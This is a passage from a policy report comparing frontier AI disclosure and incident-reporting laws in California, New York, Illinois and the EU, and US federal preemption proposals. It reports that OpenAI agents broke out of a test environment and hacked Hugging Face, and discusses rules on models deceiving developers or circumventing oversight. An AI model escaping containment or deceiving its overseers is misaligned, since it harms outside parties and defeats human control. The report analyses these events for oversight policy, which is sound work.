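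The deadlines differ more than the definitions. A developer that discovered an incident on March 1 would have until March 16 to report it to California, but only until about March 4 to report it to New York and Illinois. Developers will probably report to all three states by the shorter deadline, since they can easily send a report written for one state to another.

The penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but none of the three statutes sets a civil penalty if it fails to do so. This could matter for a startup that has raised billions of dollars to train a model but sells very little. Even for large developers the maximum is modest. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a first violation costs at most:

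$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of annual revenue

Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies publish. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of these developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its framework. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate, so a developer with weak precautions could pass by following them.

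Whistleblowers could expose what auditors miss, but SB 53 protects only a narrow group of them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments limited who qualifies. For example, an engineer who works on a model's speed and learns that colleagues hid a failed safety test does not have the new protection, because her job does not include managing safety risks. California's general whistleblower law still covers her if she reports a violation of law, but it may not if she reports a serious danger that breaks no rule.

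### How New York rewrote its act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, but only after legislators agreed to change it through a later bill, called a chapter amendment. New York governors often make such agreements. Hochul wrote in her memorandum that the act would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment brought most of the act into line with SB 53.

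According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment cleared the second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The original act was to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law, so it seems to have been in force for eight days before the amendment moved the effective date to January 2027.

The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was much stronger in several ways:

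| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safeguards | Developers had to put appropriate ones in place | Developers must follow the framework they write |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| State's access to the safety plan | Nearly complete on request | The published version, which may contain redactions |
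| Reportable incident | Includes theft of weights, failed controls and a model acting on its own, if there is evidence of increased risk | California's four categories |
| Models trained on a larger model's outputs | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment was a rollback because it removed duties that New York had already enacted. But it also added disclosures that the original act did not require: a public report with each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, and registration with the state. The original act also gave no agency the job of running the system. The Department of Financial Services now has an office for this and can charge developers for it.

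That office may also write rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. For example, it could require developers to submit their full frameworks or to supply more information after an incident. A future superintendent could remove such rules, as with the Colorado attorney general's rule on giving reasons.

The amendment made compliance cheaper for companies that have to follow both states' laws, and uniform definitions will make their reports easier to compare. Hochul's complaint about vagueness also had some basis. The original act's list of incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which could describe an agent that tidies a folder without being asked. But the act counted such behavior only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New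 York could have clarified that condition instead of dropping the category.

### Promises that became duties

Developers had promised much of what the state laws require before any state passed one. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. New York's legislature copied California's finding about these voluntary practices almost word for word. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws.

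Under these laws, a large developer can now face a penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it. But each company still decides what its framework promises, which gives it a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer writes, "We will not release a model that scores above 60% on our virology test without an outside review," and another writes, "We will consider appropriate review." The attorney general could catch the first developer in a violation but hardly ever the second.

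A company can change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can at least see the change and object to it, which they couldn't reliably do when publication was optional.

Companies became more supportive as the bills required less of them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI opposed it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that signed the EU's code of practice as compliant with California's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul agreed to sign. But a political group financed partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned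 against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had sponsored the act.

Established developers have a commercial reason to accept laws like these. They already pay people to test models and write the reports, so complying costs them less than it costs a competitor that has published nothing. That reason does not apply to liability or a ban on risky releases, which could keep them from selling a product.

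### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, separately from the high-risk systems whose rules the Digital Omnibus delayed. Since August 2, 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, on request
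- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data, using the AI Office's template

The template requires more disclosure than California's AB 2013. A large developer has to list the top 10% of the internet domains it collected data from, ranked by the amount of content. A novelist still couldn't search the dataset for her book, but she could see whether a site known for pirated books was among the main sources.

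The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so a model such as Llama 3.1 exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's.

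The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance to the AI Office in another way.

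Signatories write a safety framework and give the AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks. The EU thus relies mainly on a regulator that can read the full documents, while the American states rely more on publication. A company can redact trade secrets from the framework it publishes under California's SB 53. It must keep the full version for five years, but the law gives the state no general right to see it.

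For the first year, the AI Office could not impose penalties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a provider to fix a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the largest fine any of the three states could impose for a single violation. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

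The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not the duties for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules were delayed because standards were missing and national authorities were unprepared. General-purpose models had neither problem, because the Code was already available and one central office supervised the companies. The duties had also been in force for more than three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, so a delay would have meant suspending work that companies had already begun. Large European companies had asked for a pause that covered these duties too, but by November most leading developers had signed the Code.

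### California's first year of compliance

Developers began publishing SB 53 frameworks around the time the law took effect. Anthropic, for example, posted its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Anyone can read these documents and the reports that accompany new models, but it is much harder to tell how companies are meeting the confidential duties. The public cannot see incident reports, and according to CalMatters (2025), even legislators and the governor may receive them with trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary in 2027.

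If that summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether nothing serious happened, the definition of an incident excluded what did happen, or a company failed to report. Missing audits under New York City's hiring law are just as hard to interpret.

At least one group has accused a developer of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, challenged OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required, at that risk level, protections against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging its developer's work, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

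Before SB 53, the dispute would have been about a company's reputation, but it now raises a legal question that only the attorney general can take to court. No enforcement action under the law had become public by early December 2026. The case also shows how much depends on drafting, because a company whose framework supports two readings can defend itself with the more lenient one.

There is little independent evidence on whether SB 53 has improved what companies publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, companies averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. This score provides a baseline, but the index covers many subjects that SB 53 doesn't, such as training data and energy use, so a higher score in future would be only weak evidence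 that the law had worked.

State officials still have to make basic choices about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. It defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined OpenAI, Anthropic or the state office that receives reports under the law, so their criticism of the law's reporting is more informative than their support for its general approach.

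Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) raises a different problem, that SB 53 doesn't provide for an emergency response. A developer facing an imminent danger must alert an authority within 24 hours, but the law gives that authority no new power to act on the warning.

### The Hugging Face hack under each law

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Pho reports that, according to California, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. It would have been reportable under some of the other laws and bills.

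| Law | Report required? | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably | Attorney general | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Probably | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Probably not, and not yet in effect | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
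| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not, and not yet in effect | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, if the Act covers the models involved | AI Office | 5 days for a signatory |

OpenAI had lost control of its models, but under SB 53 that counts only if someone is killed or injured. A cyberattack without human oversight can create a catastrophic risk under the law, but the damage would have had to be on the scale of $1 billion. The deception category comes closest. It would apply if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the test was not designed to provoke that behavior, and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But agents can break out of a test environment by exploiting a software flaw without deceiving anyone. The state's reading is therefore reasonable, and officials in New York and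 Illinois would have to apply the same wording.

New York's original act set a more useful test for reporting. The agents had acted in a way no user requested, and the controls meant to contain them had failed. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An AI system escaping a test and breaking into a real company seems like good evidence of that. But OpenAI could have argued that the act covered only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, which might not include one it was still testing elsewhere.

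SB 1047 defined incidents almost the same way New York's original act did. According to Pho, Wiener now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047. He is right about reporting, but that doesn't settle whether the bill's liability rules and audits were also worth having.

In the EU, the Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. It does not mention hacking, but the Code gives signatories such as OpenAI five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. A research model that OpenAI had never offered in Europe might fall outside both the Act and the Code.

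California might still have learned about the hack from OpenAI. The company must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and its framework must cover models that circumvent oversight. OpenAI could also face a penalty if it failed to follow that framework during the test, even though it didn't have to report the result. But a quarterly summary could arrive up to three months after the event, too late to help another company protect itself from the same attack.

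In August 2026, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed, saying SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). The simplest change would be to make developers report losing control of a model or having its weights stolen even if no one is killed or injured. Developers would then have to report more false alarms, but the reports are confidential and short, so the added burden would be small. The change would require another statute, because SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services widen the definition of a reportable incident.

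## Federal attempts to override state disclosure laws, 2025–2026

In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on most state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge such laws in court, withhold money from states that had them, and consider a national disclosure standard. In 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills covering frontier AI developers. Some would replace the state reporting laws, and others would let states require more. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026, and California's disclosure laws were still in force.

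### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The ban exempted laws that made AI easier to use. Negotiators tried a five-year version before the Senate removed the ban.

The moratorium would probably have covered Colorado's 2024 act, California's AB 2013 and New York City's hiring law, and it included no federal duties to replace them. Developers would not have had to post the training data summary that AB 2013 now requires.

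State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the ban, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The Senate vote to remove the ban makes opposition there look stronger than it was, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the Senate effort for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise failed.

### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

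Congress can preempt a state law by passing a statute, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. A federal agency can preempt state law with a rule, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. A President can tell agencies to use the powers they have but cannot give them new ones, and no statute lets him set aside state AI laws himself. If he announced that developers could ignore SB 53, California's frontier AI law, a developer that did so could still face a penalty in a California court.

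Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, works within these limits. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns specific tasks to four agencies and calls for the President's advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

**Litigation.** The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, although its arguments concerned discrimination rather than disclosure. The order suggests two grounds for such suits. One is that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though most of the affected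 farms were outside California. The other is that existing federal regulations already preempt the state laws, but no federal regulation yet sets disclosure requirements for frontier developers.

The order required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026. The list had to include any law that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so transparency mandates were an explicit target. The order cites a statute on the department's role in telecommunications policy, which lets the department study and advise. Listing a law does not suspend it, and only a court can decide whether a disclosure duty violates the First Amendment. The first judge to consider AB 2013 declined to block it.

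**Broadband money.** States with listed laws were to lose access to part of a broadband program that Congress created in 2021, the money left over after paying for new networks. The department had the same deadline to publish the terms. Congress may attach conditions to federal grants if it states them clearly, but an agency can't add conditions that Congress did not authorize. The order reflects this limit by applying the penalty only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Every agency was also to consider similar conditions on its other discretionary grants. A state with an offending law could keep the money without repealing the law if it agreed not to enforce it during the grant period. That option might appeal more to a small state than to California.

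**The FTC statement.** The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, was to issue a policy statement by March 11 explaining when its governing statute preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. Such a statement gives the agency's reading of the statute and does not bind courts. It would also have little effect on disclosure laws, since a company can publish a safety framework or a training data summary without changing its model's outputs.

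The order's most direct threat to transparency mandates is its instruction that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone, broadcast, cable and satellite services, consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC was to begin within 90 days after the Commerce Department identified the onerous state laws. The order names no statute that gives the FCC power over AI models, and offering a chatbot over the internet doesn't make a developer a telephone company. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to stop states from adopting their own net neutrality rules because the agency could not preempt state law in an area it had no authority to regulate. An AI disclosure standard would be open to the same objection.

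None of these steps had overridden a state disclosure law by December 2026. The order's political effect is harder to measure, because there is no court record when a legislator drops a bill for fear of losing federal money.

### The June draft: a three-year ceiling

The White House needed Congress to override state laws, and by mid-2026 some members were willing to do that in exchange for federal safety rules. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own federal blueprint the same week. OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones.

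The draft did much the same. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and developers to publish a report with each new model. Developers would report incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Private verifiers licensed by CAISI would also check every six months whether large developers were managing catastrophic risks adequately.

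In return, for three years, states could not keep or enforce any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. They could still regulate how companies offer and use AI products, and general laws, such as those on civil rights and privacy, would still apply. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the three state frontier laws as "federalized", because the draft would adopt similar duties nationally. AB 2013 would get no federal replacement. Trahan's office objected that AB 2013 applies to startups and open-source developers as well as large companies. The draft would also preempt California's requirement to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, audio and video, and have a federal agency write voluntary standards instead.

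Deciding which laws regulate "development" would be difficult. Colorado's SB 26-189 requires a developer that sells decision software to a lender to describe the software's training data to that lender. The lender uses the description after the sale, but the developer has to collect the information while building the software. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws mix development and use in this way.

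Both Republicans and Democrats criticized the draft's preemption clause. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

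### The FRONTIER Act: narrower, with no end date

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a shorter bill. They introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text, would require more disclosure than SB 53 in several ways:

- Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. Stolen weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack.
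- A developer that redacted a published document would have to send the government the full version. California has no general right to see it.
- Federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to publish vague promises.
- Large developers would undergo a yearly audit and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The very largest would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate.
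- Each day of a violation would count separately, so a company that left its framework unpublished for 30 days could owe $30 million.

The bill also defines a large developer differently, as a company that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A startup that had raised billions but sold little would have to publish a framework under the bill, whereas SB 53 requires one only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

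Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. This ban would not expire, unlike the ceiling in the June draft. It would not affect AB 2013, because the training data summaries that law requires are not about catastrophic risk. States could also keep their rules on child protection, government purchasing and companies that use AI.

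The word "new" could mean any duty that goes beyond the federal ones, or only duties that states adopt after the bill becomes law. SB 53 would survive under the second reading. The sponsors apparently intend the first, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A developer that wanted to escape SB 53 would cite the summary, and California would answer that courts apply the words Congress enacted.

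If the broader reading is correct, state duties could end before their federal replacements begin. Section 9 has no start date, so it would normally apply as soon as the bill became law. If that happened on March 1, 2027, developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish federal frameworks, and the government would have until August 28, 2027, to set up a channel for incident reports. For up to six months, developers might not have to report incidents to either California or the federal government unless someone was in imminent danger. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one began.

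The federal bill may also block state rules for companies it does not regulate. Its clause on incident reports mentions any "AI model", not just frontier models. If a state required the sepsis company to report the update that silenced its alert for nine hours, Section 9 might block that requirement even though the bill would not cover the company. A court could avoid this result by relying on the clause's heading, which refers to "frontier AI". The state could also require the hospital to report instead.

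A future administration could widen the gap, because the bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by rule, but not lower them. The official would have to take public comments and aim to cover every developer that presents a catastrophic risk. But a company released from the federal duties would not become subject to SB 53, because the bill's ceiling on state requirements would still apply. The Treasury's exemption of US companies from ownership reporting shows how broadly an agency may try to use such a power.

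State attorneys general could sue developers for violations and ask to receive incident reports, but a federal suit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. These powers are a safeguard if the federal government neglects the law, but not if it narrows the law, since the states could enforce only the federal duties that remain.

### The Senate and the November proposals

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026). The Senate was working on its own framework. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a strong federal minimum that states could exceed.

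Two House proposals followed on November 19. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would come later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier developers, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors are still taking advice on the wording, and details such as the definition of an incident could change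 how much the bill adds to state law.

### What a California developer would still have to disclose

A hypothetical company in San Francisco had $2 billion in revenue last year. Over three years, it had $4 billion in revenue and spent $6 billion developing AI. It is about to release a model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that will answer questions and make images for several million users. The table assumes that each federal proposal has become law, that its duties have taken effect, and that courts read Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors intend.

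| Disclosure | California law now | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, under federal law | Yes, under federal law | Yes, under both |
| Published report with the new model | Yes | Yes, under federal law | Yes, under federal law | Yes, at least under California law |
| Published training data summary | Yes | No, for three years | Yes, under California law | Yes, under California law |
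| Hidden marks in generated images | Yes | No, for three years | Yes, under California law | Yes, under California law |
| Outside review | None | Licensed verifier, every six months | Yearly audit, with a published summary | Required, details undecided |
| Confidential report if the company loses control of the model but nobody is hurt | No | Probably, within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Depends on the final definition |
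| Effect on state law | n/a | Ceiling on laws about model development, for three years | Ceiling on frontier disclosures, audits and incident reports | Floor |

Customers in California would lose the most under the June draft, because it drops the training data summary and the hidden marks, the disclosures ordinary users are most likely to encounter. The July bill keeps both. It would also give regulators more information than SB 53 does, but California would lose its power to ask for anything further about catastrophic risk.

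### One national rule or several

In his order, Trump argues that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for startups, and that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. Obernolte and Trahan make a less hostile case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They credit the states with serious work, but argue that AI risks cross state lines and that only a law written by both parties can outlast changes of government.

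The patchwork argument is weakest for frontier reporting, where the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law, because the three state laws already require nearly the same reports. State laws differ more on consequential decisions. Colorado's rules, for example, may cover a loan officer who reviews a software score, while California's may not. The FRONTIER Act would leave those differences in place. Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, emphasizes that the bill would cover only a handful of companies (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Those companies can also best afford to comply with several laws.

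A better argument for national rules is that the federal government can do things a state cannot. Its intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are trying to steal model weights, and it can pay for expertise, while a state emergency office that receives an alarming report may have nobody who can judge it. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from about $15 million.

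But Congress could provide all this without barring stricter state laws, and supporters of state laws argue that it should. States acted while Congress did not, and they can respond faster when a law turns out to have a gap, as SB 53 did after the Hugging Face hack. The letter to the Senate warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. A single federal law would also leave opponents only one law to attack. When the Treasury abandoned ownership reporting, no comparable national system existed to replace it. If Congress set a federal minimum that left state laws in place, developers would still have to comply with California's law even if that minimum were later weakened.

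A compromise may be possible. Americans for Responsible Innovation has elsewhere accepted narrow preemption if the federal framework is strong enough and displaces only the functions it takes over. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they designed Section 9 on that principle. They would come closer to it by limiting the ceiling to companies that the federal duties cover. Under that change, California could regulate a developer again if the Commerce Department later exempted it.

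### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, and those of the SAFE AI Act would probably start there.

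The new majority improves the chances of a floor because it will include Jacobs and Beyer. But it will also include Trahan, whose bill contains a ceiling, and opposition to preemption has never followed party lines. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, which will require some Republican support.

Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. His December order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that forbids conflicting state laws, so he has a stated reason to reject a federal minimum that lets California go further. Many Democrats have as strong a reason to reject a bill that bars stricter state laws, unless its own requirements are at least as strict as the FRONTIER Act's. If neither side gives way, the state laws stay in force.

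## Which features went with survival, and how frontier reporting laws compare

No single feature explains which AI disclosure duties have survived. Colorado's legislature replaced a statute, while federal inventories that began with a presidential order lasted, and some of the duties that cost least to meet were dropped. The clearest pattern is that legislatures have mostly cut duties that had not yet started, though the US executive branch has also ended duties that companies were already meeting. On that evidence, California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models are less likely to be cut by their own legislatures than the New York and Illinois laws, which do not start until 2027.

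### The main cases side by side

When parts of a law had different outcomes, the table lists them separately. Its entries on cost, users and overlap are rough judgments, because hardly anyone has measured them.

| Duty | Legal form | Content | Recipient | Cost to companies | Organized users | Overlap with practice | Enforcement | Needs later standards | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
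| US developer reports | Executive order | Training runs, safety tests | Federal government | Low, about 15 companies | None | Partial | Untested | Partly, rule never finished | Revoked within 15 months |
| US federal inventories | Order, then statute | Government's own AI uses | Public | None | Few | High | Weak | No | In force, growing |
| New York City hiring audits | City law | Impact ratios, notices | Public, applicants | Moderate, avoidable | None | Low | Weak | City rule, two delays | In force, few audits |
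| Colorado explanations and documentation | State statute | Facts about a tool or decision | Applicants, deployers | Moderate | Consumer groups | Partial | Attorney general | State rules pending | Narrowed, start January 2027 |
| Colorado public statements and discrimination reports | State statute | Risk management, known discrimination | Public, attorney general | Low, but legally risky | Consumer groups | Low | Attorney general | No | Dropped before starting |
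| California content moderation categories (AB 587) | State statute | Policies on disputed speech | Attorney general, public | Moderate | None evident | Partial | High fines | No | Ended by court settlement |
| California training data summaries (AB 2013) | State statute | Facts about datasets | Public | Low | Few | Partial | No assigned agency | No | In force, appeal pending |
| EU high-risk duties | EU regulation | Documentation, notices, explanations | Regulators, deployers, individuals | High | Civil society groups | Low | High fines | Yes, late | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
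| EU register of exempt systems | EU regulation | Claimed exemptions | Public | About €100 per company | Data protection authorities | Low | High fines | No | Shortened, not yet in use |
| EU marking of AI output | EU regulation | Machine-readable marks | Anyone with detection software | Moderate | Few | Partial | High fines | Yes, late | In force, short delay for older systems |
| US health model cards | Agency rule | 31 facts about a tool | Hospitals | Up to $252,000 per product a year | Some hospital teams | Partial | Loss of certification | No | Ends December 28, 2026 |
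| California SB 53 | State statute | Safety frameworks, incidents | Public, state office | Low | Few nonprofits | High | Up to $1 million | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute | Safety frameworks, incidents | Public, state office | Low | Few nonprofits | High | Up to $3 million | No | Narrowed, start January 2027 |
| EU general-purpose model duties | EU regulation | Model documentation, data summaries, risk reports | AI Office, customers, public | Moderate | Companies that build on the models | High | Up to 3% of turnover | Yes, ready in time | In force |

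### Legal form and political support

Gaikwad and colleagues argue that how long a protection lasts depends on the form of the instrument that contains it. In their account, executive inventories and protections in agency memoranda were both quick to create, but the inventories outlasted changes of administration, while the memoranda protections were easy to revoke. They describe protections in statutes as slow to create but durable.

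Colorado does not fit this well. Its governor signed the replacement for the 2024 act 13 days after legislators introduced it. The EU amended the AI Act in about eight months, while HHS took ten months to go from its proposal on health model cards to a final rule. A legislature can move faster than an agency once its main factions agree. A bill may also never become law. Canada's proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025, while a government directive that the executive can amend still gives Canadians some recourse.

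A mandate's legal form determines who must agree to roll it back. Trump ended the developer reports with his signature alone, but no governor could end SB 53 that way.

The inventories lasted partly because Congress had required them. Gaikwad and colleagues, who interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council for a study of the state, suggest another reason. An inventory fits an existing office and its reporting routine, while a complaint process with real authority needs new staff and legal standing.

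Research on other policies suggests that passing a statute does more to make a policy last. *How long do policy changes matter* summarizes a study of more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. Comparing close results helps isolate the effect of passage, because a policy that won 51% of the vote probably resembled one that won 49%. A century later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones. Smaller samples of ordinary legislation showed a similar pattern.

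AI disclosure laws may be less durable than that average. The study found that policies were less likely to persist when they attracted more public interest, and it found some signs that the same was true where lawmakers could bargain over the details. AI attracts a great deal of interest, and disclosure duties are easy to bargain over because legislators can shorten a list of required facts or move a date without voting against transparency.

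Party control also matters, though not reliably. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) cites statistical work showing that US laws last longer in their original form if one party controlled the government that passed them. Patashnik and Zelizer also warn that no single variable can explain durability. A 1986 tax reform began to unravel under George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when it passed. Colorado's Democrats similarly replaced an act they had passed themselves.

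### Supporters, cost and legal risk

HHS abolished the health model card requirement even though most commenters wanted to keep it, while two data protection bodies helped save the EU's register of exempt systems before anyone had used it. Support from a few bodies that the government must consult may protect a mandate better than support from many commenters it can ignore. The register was also far cheaper than the model cards, which may help explain why it survived.

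Colorado provides mixed evidence that inexpensive duties last. Legislators kept explanations and documentation while dropping the more expensive risk programs and yearly impact assessments. But they also dropped public statements and developers' reports of discrimination to the attorney general, which would have required little extra paperwork from a company that had already done the analysis. The reports did carry a serious legal risk, since a company that disclosed its own discrimination would have given the attorney general the beginnings of a case.

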